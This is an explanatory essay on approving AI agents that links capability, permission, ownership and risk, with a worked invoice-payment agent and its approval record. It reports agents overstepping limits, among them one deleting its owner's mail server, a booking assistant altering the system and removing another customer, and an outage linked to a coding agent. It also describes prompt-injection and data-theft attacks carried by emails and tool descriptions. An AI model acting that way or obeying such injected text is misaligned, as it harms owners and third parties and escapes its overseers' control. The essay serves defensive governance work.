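# Approving AI Agents: Linking Capability, Permission, Ownership, Approval and Risk

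## What is delegated to an AI agent and what has to be linked

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that takes several steps towards a goal and can change things outside itself. Companies already run agents that write code, deal with customers and process payrolls. These agents act on the company's behalf, so when one emails a supplier or updates a customer's record, the supplier and the customer will treat its actions as the company's own. The company therefore needs to know what the agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do, who approved that, how they judged the risk, and who is responsible for the agent today.

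Handing work to an agent is delegation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the job, which brings in accountability for the outcome and some assessment of risk. A person who is given authority usually takes on the responsibility too. A manager with the power to sign contracts, for example, also has a duty to explain them and can lose the job over a bad one. An agent can be given the authority, but no manager or court can hold it to the duty, so a person has to take on the duty. If the company does not decide who, the result is what Tomašev and colleagues call a diffusion of responsibility, in which it becomes hard to tell where moral and legal blame lies.

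### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), provides a useful parts list. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the lawyer Chan noted of the first version in January in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

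An agent is built around a model, which reads the input and works out a plan. Instructions, normally written by a developer, set the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools are functions the agent can call to read or change another system, such as a mailbox, database or payment service. Developers can connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. One agent can also call another as a tool.

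In version 1.5, IMDA added controls and logging to the core components. Controls include limits on which data and systems the agent can reach, guardrails that catch unsafe instructions or actions, and rules that require a person's consent before certain steps. Logs record what the agent did. Counting these as parts of the agent, rather than as things around it, makes sense for approval because an agent that can pay only after a person has agreed is much safer than the same model with the same payment tool and no such rule.

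*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) takes a similar view from a security perspective. It treats authority as given to the model together with its "harness", meaning the instructions, planning loop, memory, tools and connections to other agents around it. Changes to the harness can alter which actions the agent selects and how it carries them out, so an approval that names only the model leaves out much of what the approver needs to judge.

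### Acting instead of answering

When a chatbot misreads an invoice, a clerk may notice the error, and no money moves until the clerk acts. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the worries of people who govern AI inside companies, distinguishes language models, which need a human to act on their output, from agents, which can act by themselves, even on false information. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, similarly distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agentic AI, which can plan and act without human intervention.

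The clerk was a safeguard, though perhaps an unplanned one. Without the clerk, the check has to happen before the run, when someone decides what the agent may do; during the run, when the agent stops to ask; or afterwards, when someone reads the logs.

The underlying faults are mostly familiar from language models, which invent facts, misread what people want and are vulnerable to prompt injection, where the model follows text planted in an email or web page as if it were an instruction. An agent can act on these faults. IMDA's examples include appointments on the wrong date, biased choices of vendor, leaked customer details and a deleted production codebase. Errors can also grow during a task, as when an invented stock figure at an early step leads later steps to order far too much or too little. Tomašev and colleagues mention financial trades, deleted databases and emails to people outside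 the organisation as results that are hard to undo. Speed makes all of this worse, because an agent may finish an unauthorised action before anyone overseeing it can react.

### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang distinguish three things someone may mean by saying that an agent "can" release software. *Competence* is what the agent can infer or plan. *Affordance* is what actions the harness makes available, for example by including a deployment tool. *Authority* is what effects the surrounding systems will permit on the user's behalf.

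After a coding agent fixes a bug, its model may have the competence to work out how to release the corrected version to customers. If the harness has no deployment tool, the agent lacks the affordance to carry out that plan. If the tool is there, the agent can call it, and the production server then checks the agent's credentials and accepts or refuses the request, which determines whether the agent has the authority to deploy.

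Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. If the company switches to a stronger model, the agent becomes more competent, but the server still permits the same actions. Or suppose the agent's credential grants rights over a customer database that none of its tools can reach. Those rights have no effect and go unnoticed until a developer adds a database tool for an unrelated reason. The agent can then alter customer records, although no one decided that it should.

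Two terms are usually enough for approving an agent. *Capability* covers both competence and affordance, meaning what the agent can do with its model and tools, whether or not anyone has allowed it. *Permission* corresponds to authority, meaning what the surrounding systems will let the agent do. Published guidance separates these terms less clearly. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions open to an agent, includes both the agent's tools and its permissions on those tools, and lists "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms. Security writers also use "capability" for a token that grants access, which is closer to a permission.

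Zhang and Zhang argue that an agent's record of handling thousands of cases correctly should not by itself expand its permissions. Such a record shows only that the agent is likely to use its authority effectively, not that it resists prompt injection or that a newly added tool has effects as limited as those of the old one. The test results and error rates also tend to come from the agent's own sessions, which gives the agent partial control over the case for widening its authority. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model without measurements, so they do not establish how often this goes wrong in practice. They still allow a company to use track records to decide how much authority to grant within an already agreed limit, as long as good performance can never change the limit itself.

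Instructions are also easy to mistake for permissions. An instruction not to use a tool leaves both the tool and the credential in place. The model will probably follow it, but a prompt injection may get round it. IMDA advises imposing access controls that prevent the agent from calling the tool.

For some agents, the list of tools hardly narrows down what they can do. A computer-use agent has one main tool, a computer with a browser, and can use it to do more or less whatever a person could do at the same screen. Its meaningful limits are the accounts it can log in to and the rights those accounts carry.

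An agent's autonomy level, meaning how far it decides and acts without asking a person, is set separately from what it can do. One of IMDA's example agents can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot write to any of them. Another can do far more, because it can browse the web and modify files, but it needs human approval at each step.

### Approvals, approvers and owners

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "authorization" both as a right to access a system resource and as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and explicitly accept the risk. The first is a permission and the second is an approval. The difference matters because an administrator can grant the access right in a minute without anyone having made the decision.

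A *standing approval* is a decision that an agent may operate within stated limits until the approval expires, someone withdraws it or it no longer applies. An *action approval* is a less weighty decision, a person's consent to one action, or one kind of action, while the agent runs. An employee who clicks "allow" when an agent asks to delete a file has consented to that deletion, but has not judged whether the company should be running an agent that deletes files, and may not have the authority to judge that.

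The *approver* is the person or body that grants an approval and accepts the *residual risk*, the risk left once the controls are in place. NIST's *authorizing official* is a close precedent from US federal agencies, a senior official who can take formal responsibility for running a system at a level of risk the agency finds acceptable. IMDA points out that some risk always remains, and the organisation has to decide whether it is tolerable. Official advice differs on how much to tolerate. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, from six agencies, would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while IMDA's case studies include an agent that pays salaries within tight technical limits.

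*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) sets out a governance model in which an agent cannot accept risk on the company's behalf. The paper proposes a "Responsibility Anchor", a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject residual risk. Acceptance stays with a human or an institution even when an agent does the work and is recorded as having done it.

The *owner* is the named person who answers for the agent while it operates. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In that scheme, the owner personally issues the delegation as a digital credential tied to one agent. In a larger organisation, the owner and the person who authorises the agent are often different people. A head of security might approve a support agent that a service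 manager runs day to day, and the company needs both names.

Sources disagree on whether the owner must be an individual. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) requires a person with defined authority who can explain the decision afterwards, and rejects a committee, function or title as a substitute. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* accepts a role. IMDA goes further and would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a department or even a supervising agent. A role remains when its holder resigns, so it seems sensible to record both the role and its current holder. If an agent is tied to a supervising agent, someone still has to answer for the supervisor.

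*Assurance* means checking, with evidence, that the company has run the agent as approved and still does. The term is older than AI agents. Howard's *Appendix Glossary* reproduces a NIST definition of assurance as grounds for confidence that a system has adequately met its security goals, including accountability. For an agent, the checker needs an *approval record* to check against, which is the document or data entry that states what a standing approval covers, who gave it, who owns the agent and when the approval ends.

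### Four questions that link the records

A company can have all of this information without being able to connect it. For example, the access system might list permissions while the risk team keeps its assessments elsewhere and the names are in an email thread. The records are linked if someone can start from one permission, such as an invoice agent's right to pay a supplier, and find the answers to four questions.

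*Which capability does this permission release?* The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The access covered patching, but nobody had worked out what else it allowed.

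Without a record of who granted an agent a permission, an investigator cannot tell whether someone decided to allow it or a default was left in place. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The blame might fall on the person who asked, on the owner, who had not configured access controls, or on the developers, whose framework gave the agent unrestricted shell access (the power to run commands on the machine).

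An agent's approval also has to be linked to the risk judgement behind it. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A link to the original risk assessment would have let a reviewer see that the assessment assumed the agent would be much less important than it became.

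The name of the person who approved an agent two years ago may not tell you who is responsible for it now, because agents can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to switch them off. The problem is harder when several agents share a task. If they jointly approve a faulty payment, the logs may be too fragmented to show which component caused the error. Naming an owner gives one person the job of stopping the payments and finding out what happened, though it doesn't fix the logs.

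## What an approval should cover

An owner can only answer for an agent if the company knows which agent it approved and for what. A line such as "AI assistant for accounts, approved in March" is too vague. By August the assistant may run on a different model and have a new payment tool, and nobody could tell from that line whether the approval still applies. The record should be precise enough that someone who had no part in the decision can compare it with the running agent and see any difference.

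### The invoice agent

In this example, a UK company's suppliers email their invoices to a shared mailbox. An AI agent reads each email, extracts the invoice and looks up the purchase order, which is the company's record of what it agreed to buy. The agent pays if the supplier, order number and amount on the invoice match the purchase order and the supplier is registered, meaning that finance staff have checked its bank details and entered them in the company's supplier register.

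The agent may make payments of up to £500 each, and £10,000 a day in total, without asking. Above either limit, it prepares the payment and waits for an accounts clerk to approve it. It sends invoices it cannot match to the clerk's queue. The work is routine, but the agent spends money based on emails that anyone can send.

### Describing the agent in seven fields

The approver can describe this agent under seven headings: model, application, data, tools, actions, autonomy level and permissions.

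For the *model*, the approver should record the provider, the name and the dated version. "The latest version" is not enough, because the provider could then replace the model without anyone at the company deciding to, and the new one might misread invoices that the old one handled well. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide to authorising agents written with the consultancy Capgemini, points out that many of a company's agents may share one model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. If every record names the model, the company can quickly find the agents it needs to stop. The model can't be the only entry, though, because the approval would then look just as valid after a developer had added a payment tool.

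The *application* is what surrounds the model, including its instructions, memory and code. Version numbers work well for the instructions and code, but memory changes every day, so the approver should describe what kinds of information the agent may keep, for how long, and who or what can add to it. Suppose a supplier's email mentions a £20 handling fee that never appears on purchase orders, and the agent saves this as a rule. The model and instructions stay the same, but the agent now overpays that supplier every time. Zhang and Zhang suggest judging changes like this by whether the changed part can influence an action that the approval is meant to control.

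For *data*, the approver should list each source down to the folder or table, since "the accounting system" may include payroll. The approver should also record why the agent needs each source. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes an agent approved to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it looks up customers' purchase histories, cross-references their bills and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but nobody agreed to it. The approver should also note who can write to each source. IMDA contrasts an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain with the open web, whose content is untrusted. The invoice mailbox is also untrusted, even though it is on the company's own server, because outsiders can send email to it.

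*Tools* need a name, a version and a list of side effects. An MCP server can offer several tools and its operator can add more, so someone who approves "the accounting server" also approves any tools added later. The World Economic Forum recommends that companies list every MCP connection, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. Side effects matter because, as Zhang and Zhang note, a tool may do more than the call to it suggests. A tool called "create payment" might also email the supplier a payment notice, so approving it would let the agent send messages without anyone having considered whether it should.

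An agent can use the same tool for very different *actions*. In *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, Lavanya Subbarayalu, a consultant at PwC, describes an insurer's agent that wrongly confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included a protection against losses. A human reviewer caught the mistake three weeks later. The agent was allowed to read the product information, but no one had decided what it could promise to a customer. Subbarayalu therefore recommends cataloguing actions and deciding on each one separately. A customer service agent might be allowed to read records freely, draft replies, and propose payments for someone to approve, but not to delete anything.

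This catalogue should include statements to outsiders as well as payments. Each entry should have a verb, an object and a limit, as in "pay a registered supplier up to £500 against an open purchase order". "Handle invoices" is too broad, because it could include disputing a bill or agreeing to a late fee.

The approver should also record the *autonomy level* for each action by writing down what starts a run, what the agent decides alone and where it must stop and ask. In IMDA's case study of the Singapore bank OCBC, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. They work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions. If the approver leaves this field out, a developer could remove the requirement for the clerk's consent to large payments without contradicting the record.

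Finally, the approver should copy the *permissions* from the systems that grant them, not from the project plan. Two more of Subbarayalu's examples show why. A banking agent requested a transaction through a broad service credential when a narrow one would have been enough, and an IT agent used the access it needed to diagnose a fault to change the live configuration. The invoice agent's £500 limit might exist only in its instructions, while the payment account accepts £50,000. Writing the action and the permission side by side makes this gap obvious.

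### Purpose, limits and people

The seven fields describe an agent, but a reader also needs to know what it is for and when it has to stop. A short statement of purpose helps settle cases that the other fields don't. The World Economic Forum also asks for a "misuse boundary statement", a list of the conditions that would put the agent outside its intended use.

The record should list forbidden actions as well as allowed ones, because an agent can reach an allowed goal by a route that nobody thought of. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. Booking classes was allowed, but a ban on altering other people's bookings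 would have given a developer something specific to block and test. No list will cover every shortcut, so the approver should concentrate on those that would do the most harm.

The operating environment covers where the agent runs, who uses it and what the approver assumed about its surroundings. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to tie an agent's authority to the evidence for it, gives the example of a trading agent that a firm evaluated under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. A reviewer can notice this only if the approver wrote the assumptions down. For the invoice agent, these assumptions include the currency, the usual number of invoices and the hours when staff are around.

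The approver should list the controls that the risk judgement depends on, because someone may otherwise remove one without knowing its purpose. Suppose the clerk checks each day's payments before the agent starts again the next morning. The agent can then pay out at most £10,000 wrongly before the clerk checks. If the company drops the check to save time, and a fault goes unnoticed for a five-day week, the wrong payments could reach £50,000, which is five times the risk the finance director accepted, even though the agent has not changed.

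The owner and the approver should both sign the record. The World Economic Forum, which calls them the deployment owner and the risk owner, requires both signatures. It also advises companies to decide in advance who settles a disagreement between the risk owner and the person running the agent. Even in a small company, the owner and the approver should be different people, because someone whose workload the agent reduces is not a good judge of whether its risks are acceptable.

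An expiry date means someone has to decide again whether to approve the agent. Subbarayalu gives the example of a marketing agent that keeps reading live customer data for three months after its campaign has ended, because nobody shut it down. With an expiry date at the end of the campaign, the approval would have lapsed by default. Conditions for withdrawal deal with problems that can't wait until the expiry date. They should be observable events, such as a payment to an unknown account, because people will argue about whether a condition like "loss of confidence in the agent" has been met.

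### Why the approver has to judge the fields together

Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can each be acceptable alone, but an agent that combines all three lets an attacker steal the data. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025).

The attack works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from anyone else's. An attacker can email an assistant and ask it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox, and the assistant may well do it. Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't get instructions to the agent, and without an outward channel the agent can't send the data out.

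A single tool can combine all three. The official MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting service, could read public issues, which anyone can write, as well as private code, and could publish changes where an attacker would see them. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the holes of this kind in their own products, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. Vendors can't do this for a company that combines tools from different sources. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because an attacker can word a malicious message in endless ways. The problem has persisted, and Willison has now collected 30 posts about it, some from 2026.

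The invoice agent could easily end up with all three. The email administrator approves access to the mailbox, the finance system's administrator approves access to the supplier register, and a developer adds a tool for answering suppliers' questions. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let a stranger email the agent and ask for every supplier's bank details.

The simplest solution is to remove the reply tool and let the clerk answer suppliers. Data could still get out through less obvious channels. Willison's list includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link for someone to click, so the agent's notes to the clerk should be plain text with no working links. The payment tool's automatic emails to suppliers must also be turned off. The reference on a bank transfer could carry a little data to whoever receives the money, so it should contain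 only the invoice number.

An attacker can steal money without private data if the agent reads untrusted emails and has a payment tool. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that malicious prompts in phishing emails could persuade an agent that monitors email to download malware. A false invoice could similarly persuade an agent to pay an attacker. The agent's best protection is that it can only pay registered accounts against real purchase orders, but this only works if ordinary code does the checking. If the model checks whether an invoice matches a purchase order, a malicious email can mislead it into accepting a false invoice.

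Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two maps, one showing who has passed authority to whom and the other showing where information comes from and where it can go. A mailbox appears on both because the agent needs authority to read it and because it is a source of hostile instructions. IMDA similarly recommends "taint tracing", or following untrusted data through the whole workflow. An approver can do a rough version on paper by marking every source that outsiders can write to and every tool that changes or sends something, then drawing the routes between them.

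Small permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. With only a limit of £500 per payment, the agent could make a thousand payments in a day and spend £500,000. The daily limit stops it after 20 payments of £500. Surapani and colleagues call such limits "aggregation bounds" and identify them as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Spending is easier to limit because a payment service can add it up. It is much harder to say how many harmless facts about a supplier an agent can combine before the result becomes sensitive.

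### The approval record for the invoice agent

The company's completed record might look like this. The names and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay small, routine supplier invoices on time, so that the clerk can concentrate on large or unusual ones |
| Model | Provider's general model, version dated 1 October 2026; automatic updates off |
| Application | Instructions version 7; code release 2.3. The agent may remember invoice numbers and payment status for 90 days. It may not save rules or instructions from emails |
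| Data | Invoice mailbox (untrusted, as anyone can write to it); purchase orders and supplier register (confidential). Nothing else in the accounting system |
| Tools | Read mailbox; read purchase orders; read supplier register; create payment (supplier emails off, invoice number as the only reference); add plain-text note to clerk's queue. Versions as in the tool registry |
| Actions | Match invoices to purchase orders. Pay a registered supplier when the order number matches and the amount is no more than the sum still due on the order. Send everything else to the clerk |
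| Autonomy level | Starts when an invoice arrives. Pays alone up to £500 per payment, including VAT, and £10,000 a day. Above either limit, prepares the payment and waits for the clerk's consent |
| Permissions | Own account, shared with no person or other agent. Read-only rights to the three data sources. Right to create payments to accounts in the supplier register, within the limits above |
| Forbidden actions | Changing supplier or bank details; creating or editing purchase orders; sending email; paying the same invoice twice |
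| Operating environment | Live UK accounts; pounds sterling; working days from 10:00 to 17:00; about 50 invoices a day |
| Controls relied on | Ordinary code checks each match. The payment service enforces the limits. The clerk checks the previous day's payments before 10:00. The system logs every tool call. The owner and the clerk can each stop the agent |
| Residual risk accepted | Up to £10,000 in wrong payments before a person next checks; some of it may be unrecoverable |
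| Owner | Accounts payable manager, currently Ruth Ellison |
| Approver | Finance director, currently David Mercer |
| Approved and expires | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027 |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A payment to an account outside the register; evidence that text in an email changed what the agent did; two missed morning checks in a row; no one in the owner's post |

A good way to test the wording is to try some requests on it before the agent goes live.

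A registered stationery supplier emails an invoice for £320. The order number is correct, £320 is still due on the order, and the agent has paid out £4,100 that day. The agent can pay without asking. The payment would bring the day's total to £4,420, well below the daily limit, and nothing in the email calls for any other action.

Another registered supplier sends a correct invoice for £280 but asks to be paid into a new account because it has changed banks. This request is clearly outside the approval, even though the amount is small and the order is real, because the agent may not change bank details and may only pay accounts in the register. It should send the email to the clerk, who can check for fraud by ringing the supplier on a number the company already holds.

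The record does not settle what should happen when a supplier sends two £450 invoices on the same day for one £900 order. Read literally, it allows both payments, because each is below £500 and together they equal the sum due. But the limit is meant to ensure that a person checks larger purchases, and the clerk would have seen this one if it had arrived as a single invoice. The supplier may have made two deliveries, or may have learnt that small invoices get paid faster. The payment service would not flag either payment, because each is within the limit.

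The approver has to decide what the limit means. Under "£500 per purchase order in any 30 days", the second invoice would go to the clerk. Under "£500 per payment, even if several payments relate to one order", the approval would cover both invoices. Until David Mercer has decided, the agent should treat such cases as outside the approval. Neither the agent nor its developer should pick the more convenient reading, since that would change how much risk the company has accepted.

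### Templates that already exist

Companies can base these records on existing templates. Model cards describe a model's training, test results and known limits. System cards describe how a developer has built the model into a product, and agent cards extend this to tools and memory. The World Economic Forum (2025) compares an agent card to a résumé that a company reads before bringing the agent in. The comparison fits because a résumé describes a person's abilities and leaves the employer to decide what they are allowed to do. An approver can take the technical details from these documents, but not the limits on what the agent may do or the names of the people responsible for it.

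An agent register helps a company know which agents it has. IMDA advises issuing and tracking all agents' identities and permissions from one central system, so that the company can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. According to TechInformed, the guidance from the six security agencies goes further, calling for a trusted registry that ties each agent to its authorised role and for operators to refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it. Teams then have to register their agents, because unregistered ones won't work. But an agent can be registered without anyone having assessed it properly.

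A tool registry does the same for tools. ISACA suggests recording who owns each tool, why the company needs it, what data it can reach, what side effects it has, which version the company has approved and when someone will next review it. The reviewer should also find out who published the tool and whether its description contains hidden instructions, because the agent reads that description when it chooses which tool to use. With a separate registry, ten agents can use the same mailbox tool after one review. But the reviewer of a mailbox tool can't know which agents will combine it with a payment tool, so each agent's approver still has to consider the combination.

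ISACA proposes a minimum record that a company should require before any agent goes live. It covers what the agent is, its owner and purpose, its lifecycle stage, its tools, how it delegates work, its permitted and prohibited actions, logging, exceptions and retirement. This is a sensible start for a small company, but it doesn't list an approver or an expiry date as separate items, and both are worth adding.

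The World Economic Forum's template, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), is the most complete of these. Its seven parts cover the agent's identity and scope, the operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and changes, and sign-offs. Teams sort actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, they record whether it is reversible, who has to approve it and where to escalate a problem. A company writes one profile per deployment, so an agent that works in two departments may need two.

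The ACAP is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and the Forum calls it an early contribution that will need revision. It includes no data on whether companies that use it have fewer incidents. It also relies on scheduled reviews and triggers for re-authorisation, so if everyone forgets a review, the agent keeps running. An expiry date would be safer because the approval would end without anyone having to act.

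Software could check some of this automatically. The Agent Authorization Envelope is a machine-readable format with three compulsory blocks, which cover the agent's mandate, its constraints and how long the authorisation lasts. It is an Internet-Draft published through the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, and is not yet a standard itself. A system could use such a file to refuse an agent whose authorisation has expired, but someone would still have to write down the purpose and accept the risk.

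### Effort and ageing

One objection is that all this takes work and the result soon goes out of date. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, complained about the amount of work in response to draft AI guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. It argued that the guidelines could require full AI governance even for low-impact internal tools, such as anomaly detection software, and that this seemed disproportionate. The regulator's deputy managing director, Ho Hern Shin, however, had called the guidelines "proportionate" and "risk-based", according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

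According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the final version was issued on 7 October 2026 and kept a wide scope, applying to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later.

ASIFMA has a point about low-impact tools. An agent that summarises public news for one employee doesn't need sixteen rows, and the World Economic Forum agrees that the level of detail should depend on the risk. But few companies are close to keeping too many records. ISACA cites a survey of 383 IT and security professionals in which fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. A security company commissioned the survey and may benefit from a gloomy result, but the shortfall is large enough to take seriously.

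The more serious problem is that records go out of date. A team may change an agent's instructions every week, and a detailed but wrong record can mislead a reviewer more than a short, accurate one. The best answer is to collect most of the technical detail automatically. The model version, code release, list of tools and account permissions are already in configuration files and access systems, so a script can collect them every night. The World Economic Forum wants the ACAP to move towards a machine-readable format in which software tracks versions and shows what has changed.

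A script can fill in only part of the approval record, because the agent's configuration doesn't show what anyone agreed to. If a developer adds a tool and the script copies it into the record, the company has approved the tool by accident. The company should keep the approved version fixed and compare the nightly copy with it. For the invoice agent, the script could fill in the model, the tools, the permissions and most of the application and data entries. People would still have to write the purpose, the forbidden actions, the accepted risk, the names and the dates. This would take about half a page, which is reasonable for an agent that can spend £10,000 a day.

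## How permission is granted, enforced and passed on

Even with a signed approval record, the invoice agent can't pay anyone until an administrator creates an account for it, gives that account rights in the company's systems and sets the limits those systems will enforce. If the administrator makes a mistake, the agent's permissions will differ from what the finance director approved, even if the approval record was carefully worded.

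### From the approval record to a payment

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether an action is authorised after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs, because the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal. For the stationery supplier's £320 invoice, this means deciding after the agent has read the email, found the purchase order and requested a call to the "create payment" tool with a supplier, an amount and an invoice number, but before any money moves.

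The payment service first has to establish who is calling (authentication). IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, for example by signing requests with a key that no other program holds. However, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out that SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying running software, shows which container (a packaged program) is running but not which model. If someone switched the invoice agent to a different model, the identity check would still succeed, so the company still needs the nightly comparison with the approval record.

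The agent also presents a credential, which is data that shows what it may do. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it, including a thief. A better kind is a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access without handing over a password. The token has a *scope*, a list of permitted operations. Scopes are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, content or purpose. A similar scope for creating payments would leave out the £500 limit.

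Limits can therefore disappear between the approval and the credential, even if every component works correctly. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this properly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between two sets:

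*effects the credentials and checks make possible* ⊆ *effects the approved policy allows*

Everything in the left-hand set must also be in the right-hand set. If the payment service would accept £2,000 from the invoice agent, the condition fails, even if the agent never tries to pay that much. Watching the agent behave well for a month therefore doesn't show that its permissions are right. An administrator should use the agent's credential on a test system to try a payment of £501, a payment to an unregistered account and a twenty-first payment of £500 in one day. The service should refuse all three. A service that is too strict still meets the condition and only prevents some useful work.

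The limits can be in the credential or in the receiving service. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can attach details of a specific transaction to an access request. But the daily limit belongs in the payment service, because that service can add up all of the agent's payments.

For the £320 invoice, the service checks that the agent is genuine, its right to pay is still valid, the supplier is registered and the payment is within both limits. It then pays and writes a log entry that links the payment to the agent and its approval. It repeats these checks for every payment, a principle known as complete mediation. The service should also log refused requests, because a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

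### Whose identity the agent uses

The invoice agent acts under its own account, which holds its rights. The log shows the agent's name, and the company can switch the account off without locking out an employee.

Other agents act for a particular user. For example, an assistant that answers the accounts clerk's questions about orders might send both its own name and the clerk's with each request. The receiving system can then apply the limits on both the agent and the clerk. Since the same agent may sometimes act independently and sometimes for a user, IMDA advises recording which it was doing.

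An agent can also use a user's credentials, as when the clerk gives it a password or lets it work in a browser that is already logged in. The receiving system then treats the agent as the clerk. It gives the agent every right the clerk has, including the right to change suppliers' bank details, and logs the agent's actions as the clerk's. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can access, rules this out by requiring that agents have an identity separate from their users'.

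Borrowing the clerk's rights can be risky even though the agent can do nothing that the clerk couldn't already do. Companies often give employees broader rights than they need and rely on their judgement not to misuse them. An agent with the same rights may not hesitate where an employee would, and it works much faster.

An outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025 shows how much a person's permissions matter when an agent works alongside them. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused the 13-hour outage. The tools involved reportedly had a human operator's permissions, and no second person had to review their changes.

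Amazon disputes much of this. In its own account, the incident briefly interrupted one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon adds that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

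Both sides therefore agree that the permissions were too broad. These accounts don't show exactly what the role allowed, whether Kiro used the engineer's login or its own, or whether anyone consented to the deletion. Even if Amazon is right that the fault wasn't specific to AI, someone approving an agent still needs to check what a role allows before connecting the agent to it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

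### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the rights that the task requires. This is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent chooses its own steps. Zhou and Zhang note that the rights an agent needs depend on its plan. An agent could process a set of records locally or send a larger set to an outside analysis service. If the local plan would work, granting the rights for the outside service is too much, even if that plan needs all of them. The invoice agent could download every purchase order to find the right one, or look up a single order by its number. The company should choose the lookup first and then decide on the rights.

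Even narrow rights can be misused by someone who doesn't hold them. In the *confused deputy* problem, someone without authority tricks a trusted program into using its own authority for them. For example, a fraudster who can't log in to a company's payment service can email its invoice agent and try to persuade it to pay. The payment service then receives a request from the real agent with a valid credential, so authentication doesn't stop it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of language models.

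Instructing the agent never to pay an unregistered supplier wouldn't reliably stop this, because the fraudster's email might override the instruction. If the payment service instead checks the destination account against the supplier register, the email's wording makes no difference, because the email isn't an input to the check. IMDA adds that instructions tend to vary between users, while a rule in the system can apply to everyone.

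Fixed rules also have limits. IMDA accepts that a model can be a better safeguard than a fixed rule against risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content. The payment service would still accept a false invoice for £300 from a dishonest registered supplier if £300 was due on a real order, so the clerk has to catch it in the morning check.

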